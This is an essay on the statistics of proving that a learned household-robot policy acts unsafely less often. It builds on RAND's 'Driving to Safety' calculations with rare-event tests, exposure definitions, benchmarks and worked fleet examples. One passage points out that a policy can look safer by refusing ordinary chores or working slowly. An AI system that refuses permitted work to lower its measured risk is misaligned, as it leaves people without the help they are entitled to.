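# How much operating experience is needed to show that a robot policy acts unsafely less often

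## The RAND calculation and the statistics behind it

A robot policy is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings and instructions into movements. In older factory robots, engineers wrote that program by hand. A learned policy is a neural network that developers train, using recordings of people doing a task or practice in simulation, until its movements get the task done. Nobody can tell from inspecting the trained network what the robot will do when a child reaches across the worktop, so much of the evidence about its safety has to come from watching it work.

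An unsafe action is a movement, or a failure to move, that meets a written definition of causing or risking harm, whether or not anyone gets hurt. A harm event is an unsafe action that injures someone or does damage at a stated level of severity. A developer that replaces one policy with another will want to claim that the new one acts unsafely less often than the old one, or than the people who used to do the work. Customers, insurers and, in some workplaces, regulators will want to know whether this is true. The developer also needs to know before it installs the new policy on every robot it has sold.

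To claim that a robot policy acts unsafely less often is to make a claim about a rate, which is the number of events divided by the exposure. Exposure is the amount of operation in which an event could have occurred, measured in hours, tasks or miles. The benchmark rate is the rate the new policy has to beat. For serious harm both rates are low, and low rates take a long time to measure. This problem arose early for self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how many miles these cars would have to drive to prove anything about their rates of death and injury. The same arithmetic applies to a kitchen robot, with hours or tasks in place of miles.

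Kalra and Paddock started by comparing the record of human drivers with the largest record of autonomous driving available to them. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year. In 2013, crashes killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 per 100 million miles, and there were 2.3 million reported injuries, or 77 per 100 million miles. Between 2009 and 2015, Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had 11 crashes, two with injuries and none with a death. (Driverless fleets have since driven much further.) At human rates, 1.3 million miles would produce about one reported injury and one seventieth of a death. Researchers at Virginia Tech who compared Google's cars with human drivers therefore could not draw a conclusion about injury or death rates.

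### Counting rare events

Suppose that a fleet has a true rate of λ events per mile. Over n miles the expected number of events is λn, and the number that actually occurs scatters around that expectation by luck. If events are rare, if one event makes the next neither more nor less likely, and if the rate stays constant, the count follows the Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly x events is then

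e^(−λn) × (λn)^x / x!

For a clean record, x is 0 and the expression simplifies to e^(−λn). A fleet that kills people at exactly the human rate would be expected to cause 1.09 deaths in 100 million miles, and the probability that it causes none is e^(−1.09), or 34%. About one such fleet in three would therefore finish with a perfect record despite being no safer than human drivers. The methods below limit how often this kind of luck leads to a false claim.

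### A record with no events

The most favourable case for a developer is that the cars drive without any deaths. Kalra and Paddock use a binomial model, which treats each mile as a trial that the car either passes or fails. For very small failure probabilities, it gives essentially the same answers as a Poisson model. If F is the probability of a failure in any one mile, the probability of completing that mile safely is R = 1 − F. If the miles are independent, the probability of completing n miles safely is R^n.

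Now imagine a car that is only just as good as the benchmark. The tester wants a clean record so long that this car would achieve it with a probability of only 1 − C, where C is the confidence level. So

R^n = 1 − C

and, after taking logarithms on both sides,

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With C at 95% and F at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

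If a car is no better than the benchmark, a tester who requires a clean record of this length before calling it better has at most a one in twenty chance of making that claim wrongly. This is what 95% confidence means, and it is different from a 95% probability that this particular car beats the benchmark. The choice of 95% is a convention, and fields differ. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% when it tests components. Under the same formula, 50% confidence requires 64 million miles and 99% requires 422 million.

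When F is very small, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, and ln(0.05) is −2.996, so the formula gives a required exposure of about 3/F at 95% confidence. Conversely, after n units of exposure with no event, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is about 3/n. This bound is the highest rate still compatible with the data. The 3/n result is called the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in their 1983 paper "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

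A decade later, some surgeons were claiming that keyhole operations had no mortality. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published series of appendix and gall bladder removals. No patient in these series lost a limb or died because of a major blood vessel injury, but the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series. The rule is close to the exact calculation even for small samples. For 20 patients, the paper gives an upper limit of 15% by the rule and 14% by the exact calculation.

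The same rule applied to Google's 1.3 million miles without a death gives an upper bound of about 230 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly 210 times the human rate, so the record provides almost no information about the cars' death rate.

The rule also gives the size of trial needed to detect a rare harm. If a drug causes a serious reaction in 1 patient in 1,000, a trial needs 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, according to a 2017 BMJ article. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) point out in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events* that after no events among n patients, three events among another n would be quite possible, because if the true rate is at the upper bound of 3/n, the next n patients will include three cases on average.

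An upper bound is also a poor tool for ranking two policies. If one policy has run for 3,000 hours without an event and another for 1,000 hours, their upper bounds are 1 and 3 events per 1,000 hours, and the difference comes entirely from the length of the tests. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes a related point about using the rule of three to compare medical treatments, warning that each bound is pessimistic by design and that combining bounds compounds the pessimism.

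The 275 million miles are a minimum because this figure applies only if no one dies during the test. If one death occurs, the same claim can still be supported, but the multiplier rises from 3.0 to about 4.7 and the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

### Measuring the rate itself

A developer may want to know what the rate is, beyond knowing that it lies under some ceiling. That takes events, and a good many of them. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is roughly the square root of the count, so when x events have occurred in n miles, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from (x − 1.96√x)/n to (x + 1.96√x)/n. As a fraction of the estimate, the margin on either side is 1.96/√x. To bring that fraction down to a chosen precision δ, the test has to run until

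x = (1.96/δ)²

For a precision of 20%, this comes to 96 deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that corresponds to 8.8 billion miles, which the fleet of a hundred cars would take 400 years to drive. Precision improves only with the square root of the number of deaths, so a precision of 5% would require about 1,540 deaths and 141 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock recommend this approximation only where they expect more than 30 events. With no events it fails, because the interval is a single point at zero. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) criticizes its use in clinical studies for the same reason.

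The safer a product becomes, the more miles it takes to test. The test must still record 96 events, so halving the true event rate doubles the miles needed.

### Showing an improvement

Most developers would like to claim that their new system has a lower rate than the human benchmark. To test this, a statistician starts by assuming the opposite, that the system's true rate is equal to or higher than the human rate. This assumption is called the null hypothesis, and the statistician rejects it only if an observed rate that low would rarely occur by chance if the hypothesis were true.

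The tester can make two errors. The first is to declare an improvement that doesn't exist, which Kalra and Paddock call "a dangerous proposition" for policymakers and consumers. A 95% confidence level limits the chance of this error to 5%. The second is to miss a real improvement and so delay a technology that would have saved lives. The power of the test is the probability of detecting a real improvement of a given size.

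Suppose the cars really are 20% safer than human drivers, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles against 1.09. If we ignore power, the required distance is about 5 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars 225 years. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer cars about 43. The tester can reject the null hypothesis only if the cars cause about 43 deaths or fewer. But 43 is the average for the safer cars, so in half of all such tests the count will be higher by chance. The test therefore has a power of 50%, meaning a 50% chance of detecting a real 20% improvement.

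To raise the power to 80%, Kalra and Paddock use the formula

n = λ₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²

where λ₀ is the benchmark rate and λ₁ the lower rate that the developer believes it has achieved. The figure 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence level, and 0.842 from the 80% power. The answer is 11 billion miles, or 518 years. Over that distance human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the safer cars 99, and the test succeeds if the count stays at or below roughly 107. There is now some room for bad luck.

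The size of the improvement affects the required distance more than anything else in the formula, because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates. For a 10% improvement, the distance rises to about 51 billion miles. For 5%, it is 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving for the hundred cars, a figure Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous".

Injuries and crashes are more frequent than deaths, and the distances shrink in proportion.

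| Event, with the human rate per 100 million miles | To show that the rate is no higher than the benchmark, after a record with no events (95% confidence) | To measure the rate itself to within 20% (95% confidence) | To show that the rate is 20% below the benchmark (95% confidence, 80% power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths (1.09) | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
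| Reported injuries (77) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
| Reported crashes (190) | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

*Years are for 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles an hour.*

These results carry over to robots when stated as multiples of the average distance between events for human drivers. Human drivers cause one death for about every 92 million miles. Showing that an autonomous vehicle is no worse takes three times that distance without a death. Measuring its death rate to within 20% takes 96 times the distance, and demonstrating a 20% improvement takes 124 times. The multiples are the same for injuries and crashes, and they would be the same for robots. If human workers cause a given kind of harm once every N hours, a robot policy needs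 3N hours without that harm to show that it is no worse, and 124N hours to show that it is 20% better. Whether either is feasible depends almost entirely on N.

### What the calculation takes for granted

Kalra and Paddock framed the problem to find the fewest miles that could suffice, so their assumptions mostly err in the developer's favour.

"Driving to Safety" treats the human benchmark as a known number, but gives reasons to think it is uncertain. A single year's deaths only estimate the underlying rate. Drivers also fail to report many injuries and crashes, and one study estimated that official counts miss 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes. The benchmark also changes over time. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars had improved. A test that also treated the human rate as uncertain would compare two samples, and would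 need more events and more miles.

The exponent in R^n is valid only if the miles are independent. In the version published later in 2016 in *Transportation Research Part A*, Kalra and Paddock add that test miles must also match the conditions of human driving in their proper proportions, so if a tenth of human miles are in snow, a tenth of the test miles must be as well. The equivalent for a household robot is harder to arrange. A thousand hours in one tidy flat with no children and no stairs provide little information about how safely the robot would act in the flat next door.

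The remaining assumption is that the system doesn't change during the test. In a test lasting years it will change, because developers fix the faults that testing uncovers. The journal version says that still more miles may then be necessary, "because the technology will have changed". Phil Koopman, who has written books on the safety of driverless cars and of embodied AI, makes this point much more strongly in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers (Koopman, 2025). He calls the RAND paper dated and lists the limits of such calculations that have come to light since. He writes that every software update, perhaps weekly, potentially invalidates the experience gathered before it, and so does every change in the surroundings.

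This is probably the assumption that learned robot policies fit least well. Retraining can change a network's behaviour in situations where the developer did not intend to change it. Under a strict reading of the assumption, a company that installs a new policy every month can never count more than a month of exposure, however long its robots have been at work. The company could read the assumption more loosely and add up the hours of all its versions, but it would then have to argue that the old hours still apply to the new policy, and RAND's formulas do not provide that argument.

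Kalra and Paddock require proof that the cars are better than human drivers. If policymakers expect the cars to be better but would accept proof that they are at most slightly worse, a non-inferiority test might require fewer miles.

### What Kalra and Paddock concluded

"Driving to Safety" concluded that test fleets of the time could not drive enough miles to compare their death rates with those of human drivers before the cars went on sale. Such a comparison seemed feasible only for crash rates, and even that might take years.

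The obstacle is partly fleet size. In a 2016 newspaper commentary, RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra pointed out that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks. But a fleet of that size is already a deployment, and the people around it bear whatever risk the test was supposed to measure. A robot company has the same problem. It can gather hours quickly once it has put thousands of machines into homes, but the evidence was meant to justify that step.

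Kalra and Paddock argue that developers and independent testers therefore need other methods to supplement road miles, such as accelerated testing, simulation, mathematical modelling, tests of particular scenarios, and pilot studies. They don't promise that these will suffice. They expect some uncertainty to remain when the cars go on sale, and they think regulators should plan for it with rules that can change as evidence comes in. Under such adaptive regulation, pilot studies would generate data, safety boards would review the data on a fixed schedule, and regulators would then revise the safety requirements.

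## Deciding what to count, per hour of what, and against which benchmark

Kalra and Paddock could take their events, miles and benchmark from official statistics on human driving. No comparable national record exists for robots in homes. The developer of a robot policy therefore has to choose the event, the exposure and the benchmark itself, and it has a commercial interest in the result.

A developer should record in writing which events it will count, how it will measure exposure, and which benchmark it will use before it collects any data. Four possible definitions of an event and four possible measures of exposure, for example, give sixteen rates. If the developer tested each rate at 95% confidence and the tests were independent, a policy no better than the benchmark could have a chance as high as 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%, of passing at least one. The real chance would be lower because all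 sixteen rates would come from the same robots and tend to rise and fall together, but it would probably still be well above 5%. A developer that picks a rate after looking at the data therefore cannot claim 95% confidence in the result.

### The event

A developer can define an event by the injury it causes, the force of a contact, damage to property, or a list of forbidden movements.

Injury is the outcome that matters most to the people in the home, and workplace regulators already have a workable threshold for recording it. US employers must generally record a work injury if it needs more than first aid, leads to lost or restricted working days, or causes loss of consciousness. A robot company could use the same threshold, but the severity of an injury often becomes clear only later. In November 2025, a humanoid robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face at a science museum in Xiangyang,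 China. According to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* (2026), the kick knocked out one tooth at the scene and loosened another. Her family said she later lost four teeth in all and doctors could not guarantee that the scar would heal completely. A classification made on the day would have understated her injury.

A developer can exploit that delay by closing its files early, or by describing a visit to a doctor as a precaution. The definition should include a fixed follow-up period, and someone outside the company should classify each case without knowing which policy was running.

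Even neutral raters disagree about how to classify incidents. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a test, built from hospital injury reports, of how well AI models understand physical danger. Five people answered questions about each written scenario, including how severe the most likely injury would be, and the researchers threw out scenarios on which the raters disagreed too much. A company recording real injuries can't discard the ambiguous cases, so it needs a rule for them, such as always taking the more severe rating.

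Injuries also depend on luck. The same swing of a robot's arm may hit a child or pass through empty air. A definition based on contact force removes some of this luck, because it counts every contact above a limit, whether or not it hurts anyone. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that work close to people, gives limits for different parts of the body. When a robot traps a body part against something solid, the limit is 140 newtons for the hand and 65 newtons for the face. These limits are for adult workers, but a home robot will also touch toddlers and frail people. A developer that wants a low count can average the force over a longer interval, which hides sharp peaks, or leave the robot's elbows without sensors. Developers should record contacts just below the limit separately, as near misses.

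A robot can damage something without touching it. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot asked to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The arm can touch nothing except the lamp and still pull the pitcher onto the floor. A count based on a force limit would miss this. A count based on property damage would include it, but if the threshold is $100, a robot that breaks a cheap glass every week has no recorded incidents. If the count depends on complaints, a company can lower it by replacing broken items quickly and without question. The paper also includes harm to animals and damage to the robot itself, which a developer might prefer to record as maintenance.

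The remaining approach is to list actions that the robot must never take and count violations. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives examples such as pointing a knife at a person, putting a soft toy on a hot stove and serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. Violations are likely to be far more common than injuries, so a developer can measure their rate much sooner, and software can check some of them automatically. Jindal and colleagues showed AI models pictures and asked them to point at objects that they could safely handle under stated limits, such as a maximum load of 20 kg. They counted a violation whenever a model pointed inside a box drawn around a forbidden object. The models they tested in 2025 broke the rules in between 38.6% and 75% of cases. This count is clear and repeatable, but it measures wrong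 answers about pictures, and nobody knows how many such errors correspond to one injury.

The weak point of a violation count is the list of rules behind it. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that common-sense safety rules are hard to list exhaustively, and their examples show how much the rules depend on context. Picking up a chainsaw to cut the leg off a table may be right for a demolition robot but is wrong for one clearing the dinner table. A developer that knows where its policy fails can leave out the rule it breaks. Even an honest developer will add rules as it learns, which will raise the violation count even though the robot's behavior hasn't changed.

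I would expect most developers to need more than one of these definitions, with injury as the main one.

The other definitions help explain why injuries rise or fall, as long as the developer names the main definition in advance and reports the rest regardless of the results.

Every definition also has to cover failures to act and effects that appear later. A robot that leaves the kitchen with the stove on has created a hazard without making a dangerous movement. Tsai and colleagues point out that a robot that abandons a task while carrying a full container still has to put the container down safely. They also imagine a robot that wipes up paint, gets interrupted while rinsing the cloth, and later uses the same cloth on a pale chair. If the company installed a new policy between the two tasks, the old policy left the cloth dirty and the new one stained the chair, so the written definition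 has to state which policy the stain counts against.

No company can watch a million hours of video to find the events, so it will probably use software to pick out moments for people to review. When Jindal and colleagues tested models in 2025, the models were worse at recognizing risks in video than in text, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. Newer models may do better. If the software misses the same share of events under both policies, the ratio of their measured rates will still be about right. But if a developer tuned the software on the old policy's mistakes, it may miss new kinds of mistake, and the new policy will look safer than it is. People should also review a random sample of the footage that the software didn't flag.

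A robot that stands in a corner all day will score well under almost any of these definitions, because it never handles anything it could drop, spill or leave burning. A developer can also lower a policy's event rate by making it refuse more requests or work more slowly, so developers should report the amount of useful work alongside the event rate. Refusing a dangerous request is good behaviour, but a policy that achieves its low rate by refusing half of all ordinary chores has not shown that it does those chores safely.

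### The exposure

Developers should count autonomous hours, the hours in which the policy is controlling the robot. Clock hours are the easiest unit to collect but the least informative. A robot that works for 3 hours a day and charges for the other 21 has an event rate per clock hour that is one eighth of its rate per working hour.

A developer can instead measure the rate per task, to detect a policy that has become safer only by slowing down. Suppose an old policy completes six tasks an hour and causes one injury per 10,000 hours, which is one per 60,000 tasks. Its replacement completes two tasks an hour and causes one injury per 20,000 hours, or one per 40,000 tasks. The rate per hour has halved, but a household that wants the same chores done can expect 50% more injuries. Because clearing a table could count as one task or twelve, the developer has to set a fixed list of tasks and define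 what counts as completing each one.

For injuries, the hours a robot spends near people matter most. 1X, which makes a humanoid robot for housework, invites buyers on its *NEO* page to schedule chores and "come back to a cleaner home". A robot working in an empty flat can start a fire or damage property, but it can hardly hit anyone. If a software update moved more chores into the hours when residents are out, injuries per autonomous hour would fall even if the policy's movements stayed the same. Reporting hours with a person in the room separately would reveal the shift.

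Remote operation complicates the count of operating hours. 1X states that NEO works autonomously by default and that, for a chore it doesn't know, the owner can schedule a company "Expert" to guide it. 1X's order page, *NEO*, describes a robot that arrives with "basic autonomy" and also lists remote control by the owner as a feature. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* describes the experts as people in virtual-reality headsets who operate the robot at times the user has scheduled. A single robot may therefore accumulate autonomous, expert-controlled and owner-controlled hours in the same week.

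It is unclear how NEO's hours divide between autonomous and remote operation. A litigator writing on the legal news site Mondaq says NEO is roughly 60–70% autonomous, with human operators supplying the rest, but gives no source. A developer that excludes accidents under remote operation also has to exclude the remote hours. If 35% of a fleet's hours were remote, leaving them in the total would make the reported accident rate 35% lower than the true autonomous rate.

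Recent accidents with humanoids made by the Chinese company Unitree show why the record of an event should include who or what was controlling the robot. In Xiangyang, where a robot kicked out four of a five-year-old girl's teeth, a staff member was using a remote control. A museum official said that the operator had misjudged the safe distance and made a mistake in operating the robot. China Newsweek's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) adds that the operator was still in training. In March 2026 another robot, believed to be a Unitree G1, hit a boy in the face during a dance in Shaanxi province. NDTV's *Dancing Robot Slaps Child In Face At Public Show In China* (2026) reports that the robot continued its programmed routine while its handlers tried to pull it away, which suggests that the performance was scripted.

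The cause of a third accident is less certain. In June 2026 a humanoid kicked a boy in the stomach during a martial-arts show in Xinjiang. The technology site Futurism implies that someone was controlling the robot remotely, but names neither an operator nor a source. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* lists remote-operation systems among the systems allegedly involved and says the exact cause was not established. Assigning this kick to autonomous, scripted or remote hours would require the robot's control log.

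Even with a log, it isn't always clear whether to attribute a harm to the policy or the operator. A person with a handset may choose a kick while a learned controller keeps the robot balanced, so the controller may have caused a fall that happens during remote operation. A policy may also move a robot into a bad position just before an operator takes over. American crash-reporting rules for driver-assistance systems address a similar problem by including crashes in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. A robot developer could likewise count against the policy any harm that occurs within 30 seconds after an operator takes over.

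Even after the hours are separated, they differ in difficulty, because operators tend to get the chores that the policy cannot do. Imagine an old policy that does only easy chores and causes one injury per 20,000 hours. A new policy halves the injury rate on every chore, to one per 40,000 hours on easy chores and one per 10,000 on hard chores, where the old policy would have caused one per 5,000. If the new policy spends half its time on hard chores, its overall rate is one injury per 16,000 hours, which is 25% higher than the old policy's. The developer should therefore report rates for each type of chore, or weight both policies' rates to the same mix of chores.

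### The benchmark

Human workers seem the natural benchmark, since the robot may replace them. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers. It counts 100 full-time workers as 200,000 hours a year, so dividing the published figure by 200,000 gives a rate per hour. Private employers had about 2.4 cases per 100 workers in 2023, or about one per 83,000 hours. Warehousing has had around 5 cases per 100 workers in recent years, or about one per 40,000 hours.

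These figures count harm to the person doing the work, such as a cleaner's strained back or fall on a wet floor. A home robot endangers residents, visitors and anyone repairing it, so comparing its injuries to residents with cleaners' own injuries wouldn't show which is safer for residents. The relevant human rate would be how often cleaners and carers injure the people around them, and workplace statistics don't provide it.

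One source of statistics on injuries at home is the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System, which collects reports from the emergency departments of about 100 American hospitals, covering around 500,000 injuries a year according to Jindal and colleagues. The reports are detailed enough to help with writing event definitions, but they don't record how many hours people spent cooking, cleaning or climbing on chairs. Jindal and colleagues also cite the National Safety Council, an American non-profit organization, for a total of 62 million injuries in the United States in 2023. Averaged over all the hours lived by about 335 million people, that is one injury per 47,000 hours. But the hours include sleep and the injuries include car crashes and sport, so this rate gives little idea of the risk from an hour of housework.

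A developer could measure a human benchmark by recording cleaners in a sample of homes, with the same definitions and cameras it uses for its robots. It could also use the hours when remote operators control its robots, since the machine and the homes are the same. But cleaners may work more carefully on camera, and remote operators have a limited view and usually take the harder chores.

The previous policy is often a more practical benchmark. The developer can apply one definition, one kind of sensor log and one set of reviewers to both policies, and can run them during the same months in randomly assigned homes. But if the previous policy was dangerous, a new one may be safer and still be dangerous. Also, if the developer accepts any release whose rate of unsafe actions is no more than 5% higher than that of the one before, the rate can almost double over fourteen releases. Comparing every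 release with the same early policy would prevent this drift.

A fixed limit avoids both problems, and engineers already use such limits for safety functions like an emergency stop or a circuit that holds a robot below a set speed. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades these functions into performance levels. At level d, the average probability of a dangerous failure must be between one in 10 million and one in a million per hour. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, made level d the default, and the 2025 edition sets requirements for individual functions. ISO 13482, which covers personal-care robots, also assigns performance levels to safety functions.

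Engineers calculate these rates starting from data on how long each component lasts before it fails dangerously. They don't measure them by running the machine because, by the rule of three, it would take 3 million hours without a dangerous failure to show that the rate is below one in a million per hour. A single component that lasts 100 years on average has a dangerous failure rate of 1.14 per million hours, which is slightly too high for level d. To lower the rate, the engineer can add a second channel that works if the first one breaks, and self-checks that detect faults before they become dangerous. The standard then gives a failure rate for the whole arrangement, provided the designer has also guarded against faults that would disable both channels at once.

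This method depends on knowing how the parts fail and how they combine. No supplier can state the mean time to dangerous failure of a neural network's decision to pull on a lamp cord, and two copies of the same network are likely to make the same mistake. The level d limit also refers to the loss of a protective function, not to an injury. An emergency stop can fail when nobody needs it, and a working one won't keep the pitcher from falling if nobody has time to press it. A developer can use level d for the stop button and the speed limit, but needs a separate limit for harm caused by the policy and a separate argument that the policy meets it.

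### A fleet for the calculations that follow

The figures in this example are invented. A company has 1,000 household robots that each work autonomously for 3 hours a day, so the fleet accumulates 1.095 million autonomous hours a year. The company logs remote and scripted hours separately and excludes them from this total. It also reports completed tasks and the hours when someone was in the room.

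The company counts an injury as serious if it involves a broken bone, requires a hospital stay or has not healed after 90 days. Any other injury that needs treatment, including first aid at home, is minor. Outside reviewers classify each case without knowing which policy was running. An accident counts against the policy if it occurs during autonomous operation or within 30 seconds of a handover.

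The benchmark is the company's old policy, which causes one minor injury per 10,000 hours and one serious injury per million hours. The company claims its new policy halves both rates while doing the same mix of chores at the same speed.

| | Old policy | New policy, if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injuries | 1 per 10,000 hours (about 110 a year) | 1 per 20,000 hours (about 55 a year) |
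| Serious injuries | 1 per million hours (about 1.1 a year) | 1 per 2 million hours (about 0.55 a year) |

*Yearly figures are averages for the whole fleet running one policy.*

The difference in minor injuries would be obvious within a year. In most years, though, the fleet would have at most one serious injury under either policy.

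## Calculating the hours or trials required

The company in the running example believes that its new policy halves the old policy's injury rates. The number of hours it needs to show this depends on exactly what it claims. It could claim that the new policy's rate is below a fixed limit, a known benchmark rate, or the rate of another policy that the company has to measure at the same time. The last claim requires by far the most hours of operation.

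In the formulas below, L is the limit or benchmark rate in injuries per hour, so 1/L is the average number of hours between injuries at that rate. For the old policy, 1/L is 10,000 hours for minor injuries and 1 million hours for serious ones. The fleet operates for about 3,000 hours a day, or 1.095 million a year. The calculations assume that hours and trials are independent, although hours in the same home are not.

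### A rate below a fixed limit

Suppose an insurer will cover the robots only if they cause less than one minor injury per 10,000 hours and less than one serious injury per million hours. The company first decides how many injuries, k, it will allow during the test. It then finds the expected count μ at which a policy would have only a 5% chance of causing k injuries or fewer:

e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2! + … + μ^k/k!) = 0.05

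The test has to last μ/L hours. If the policy causes at most k injuries in that time, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the policy's injury rate is below L. When k is 0, the bracket equals 1 and μ is 3.0, which is the rule of three. For other values of k, μ is half of the spreadsheet function CHISQ.INV(0.95, 2k+2). Kalra and Paddock give the equivalent binomial formula in a footnote, but they use it to calculate distances only for a record with no failures.

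| Injuries allowed | Hours required | Minor injuries, limit of 1 per 10,000 hours | Serious injuries, limit of 1 per million hours | Chance of passing if the true rate is half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/L | 30,000 hours (10 days) | 3.0 million hours (2.7 years) | 22% |
| 1 | 4.7/L | 47,000 hours (16 days) | 4.7 million hours (4.3 years) | 31% |
| 2 | 6.3/L | 63,000 hours (21 days) | 6.3 million hours (5.7 years) | 39% |
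| 5 | 10.5/L | 105,000 hours (35 days) | 10.5 million hours (9.6 years) | 57% |

*Days and years are for the whole fleet running the new policy.*

The last column is the power of the test. The shortest test costs the least, but a policy that causes half as many injuries as the limit allows would fail it 78% of the time. Such a policy causes an average of 1.5 minor injuries in 30,000 hours, and one is enough to fail. A test that allows no injuries suits a policy whose injury rate is far below the limit. A policy with a true rate of a twentieth of the limit would pass 86% of the time.

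The company has to choose a row of this table before the test starts. Suppose it instead plans to stop after 30,000 hours if nobody has been hurt, continue to 47,000 hours if somebody has, and continue to 63,000 hours if it still can't make the claim. Each row alone limits the chance of a false claim to 5%, but this plan gives the company three chances to pass. A policy exactly at the limit would pass at the first point 5.0% of the time, at the second 2.6% and at the third 1.8%, for a total of 9.4%. If the company kept adding hours in this way indefinitely, such a policy would eventually pass.

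### A rate below a known benchmark

If the old policy has been running for years in similar homes, the company can treat that policy's injury rate as known. To show that the new policy's rate is lower, the company can use the same test with L set to the old policy's rate. It must also plan for power by assuming an improvement, here a halved rate, and raising k one step at a time until a policy with that improvement would pass at least 80% of the time.

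Allowing 12 injuries instead of 11 raises the chance that a policy with half the benchmark rate passes from 79% to 82%. The test then lasts 19.4/L hours, during which a policy at the benchmark rate would cause 19.4 injuries on average and the improved policy 9.7. That is 194,000 hours for minor injuries, or 65 days for the fleet, and 19.4 million hours for serious injuries, or about 18 years.

These figures are higher than those from the RAND formula, which relies on a normal approximation. It replaces the Poisson distribution with a bell curve, and for rare events this can go badly wrong. Take a new policy that cuts the rate by 80%, so that λ₁ is 0.2L and the gap between the rates is 0.8L. The formula then gives

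n = 0.2L × [(1.645 + 0.842) / 0.8L]² = 1.9/L

A period of 1.9/L hours is shorter than the 3.0/L hours that the company would need even if nobody were hurt. A policy no better than the benchmark has a 14% chance of causing no injuries in 1.9/L hours, nearly three times the 5% that the test is supposed to allow. The exact calculation gives 6.3/L hours, with at most two injuries allowed.

The error has two causes. The improved policy would cause an average of only 0.4 injuries in 1.9/L hours, and a count that is nearly always 0 or 1 doesn't follow a bell curve. The formula also calculates random scatter from the new policy's low injury rate, but a false claim of improvement happens when the new policy is no better than the benchmark, and the counts then vary more.

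| True reduction in the rate | RAND's approximation | Exact test | Injuries allowed in the exact test | Fleet time, minor injuries | Fleet time, serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 124/L | 141/L | 121 | 1.3 years | about 130 years |
| 50% | 12.4/L | 19.4/L | 12 | 65 days | 18 years |
| 80% | 1.9/L | 6.3/L | 2 | 21 days | 5.7 years |
| 90% | 0.8/L | 4.7/L | 1 | 16 days | 4.3 years |

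*All tests have 95% confidence and are meant to have at least 80% power. Fleet times are for the exact test.*

Kalra and Paddock's example of a 20% improvement involves about 99 deaths, well within the range for which they recommend the approximation, yet the exact test requires 14% more exposure than the approximation does. For the larger improvements that a robot developer might hope for, the exact test is the only safe choice, and it takes no more effort in a spreadsheet.

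The test must last at least 3.0/L hours, however large the improvement. Even if the new policy never injured anyone, it would take 2.7 years of fleet operation to show that it causes fewer serious injuries than the old one.

### A rate below another policy's

The company often won't know the old policy's rate well enough to treat it as fixed. The old policy may have run in different homes, or before the company started recording minor injuries properly. In that case, the company can randomly assign robots to the two policies, run both during the same months, and compare the counts.

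Both rates are now estimates, and luck can push either of them up or down. If each policy runs for n hours, the variance of the difference between the measured rates is (λ₀ + λ₁)/n, and the normal approximation gives

n = (λ₀ + λ₁) × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²

for each policy. With λ₀ equal to L and λ₁ equal to half of that, n is 37/L. This is nearly twice the 19.4/L hours needed against a known benchmark, and the company has to run the old policy for just as long as the new one, so the total is almost four times as large.

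| True reduction in the rate | Hours for each policy | Fleet time, minor injuries | Fleet time, serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 278/L | 5.1 years | about 510 years |
| 50% | 37/L | 8 months | 68 years |
| 80% | 12/L | 11 weeks | 21 years |

*95% confidence and 80% power, with half the robots running each policy.*

An exact version of this test uses only which policy caused each injury. If two equally dangerous policies run for the same number of hours, each injury is as likely to come from one as from the other. Suppose there are 60 injuries. The company can claim an improvement if the new policy caused 23 or fewer of them, because the chance of that would be less than 5% if the policies were equally dangerous. A policy with half the old injury rate would cause 20 of the 60 on average. The exact test needs up to about a tenth more hours than the formula gives, or roughly 40/L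 for a halved rate.

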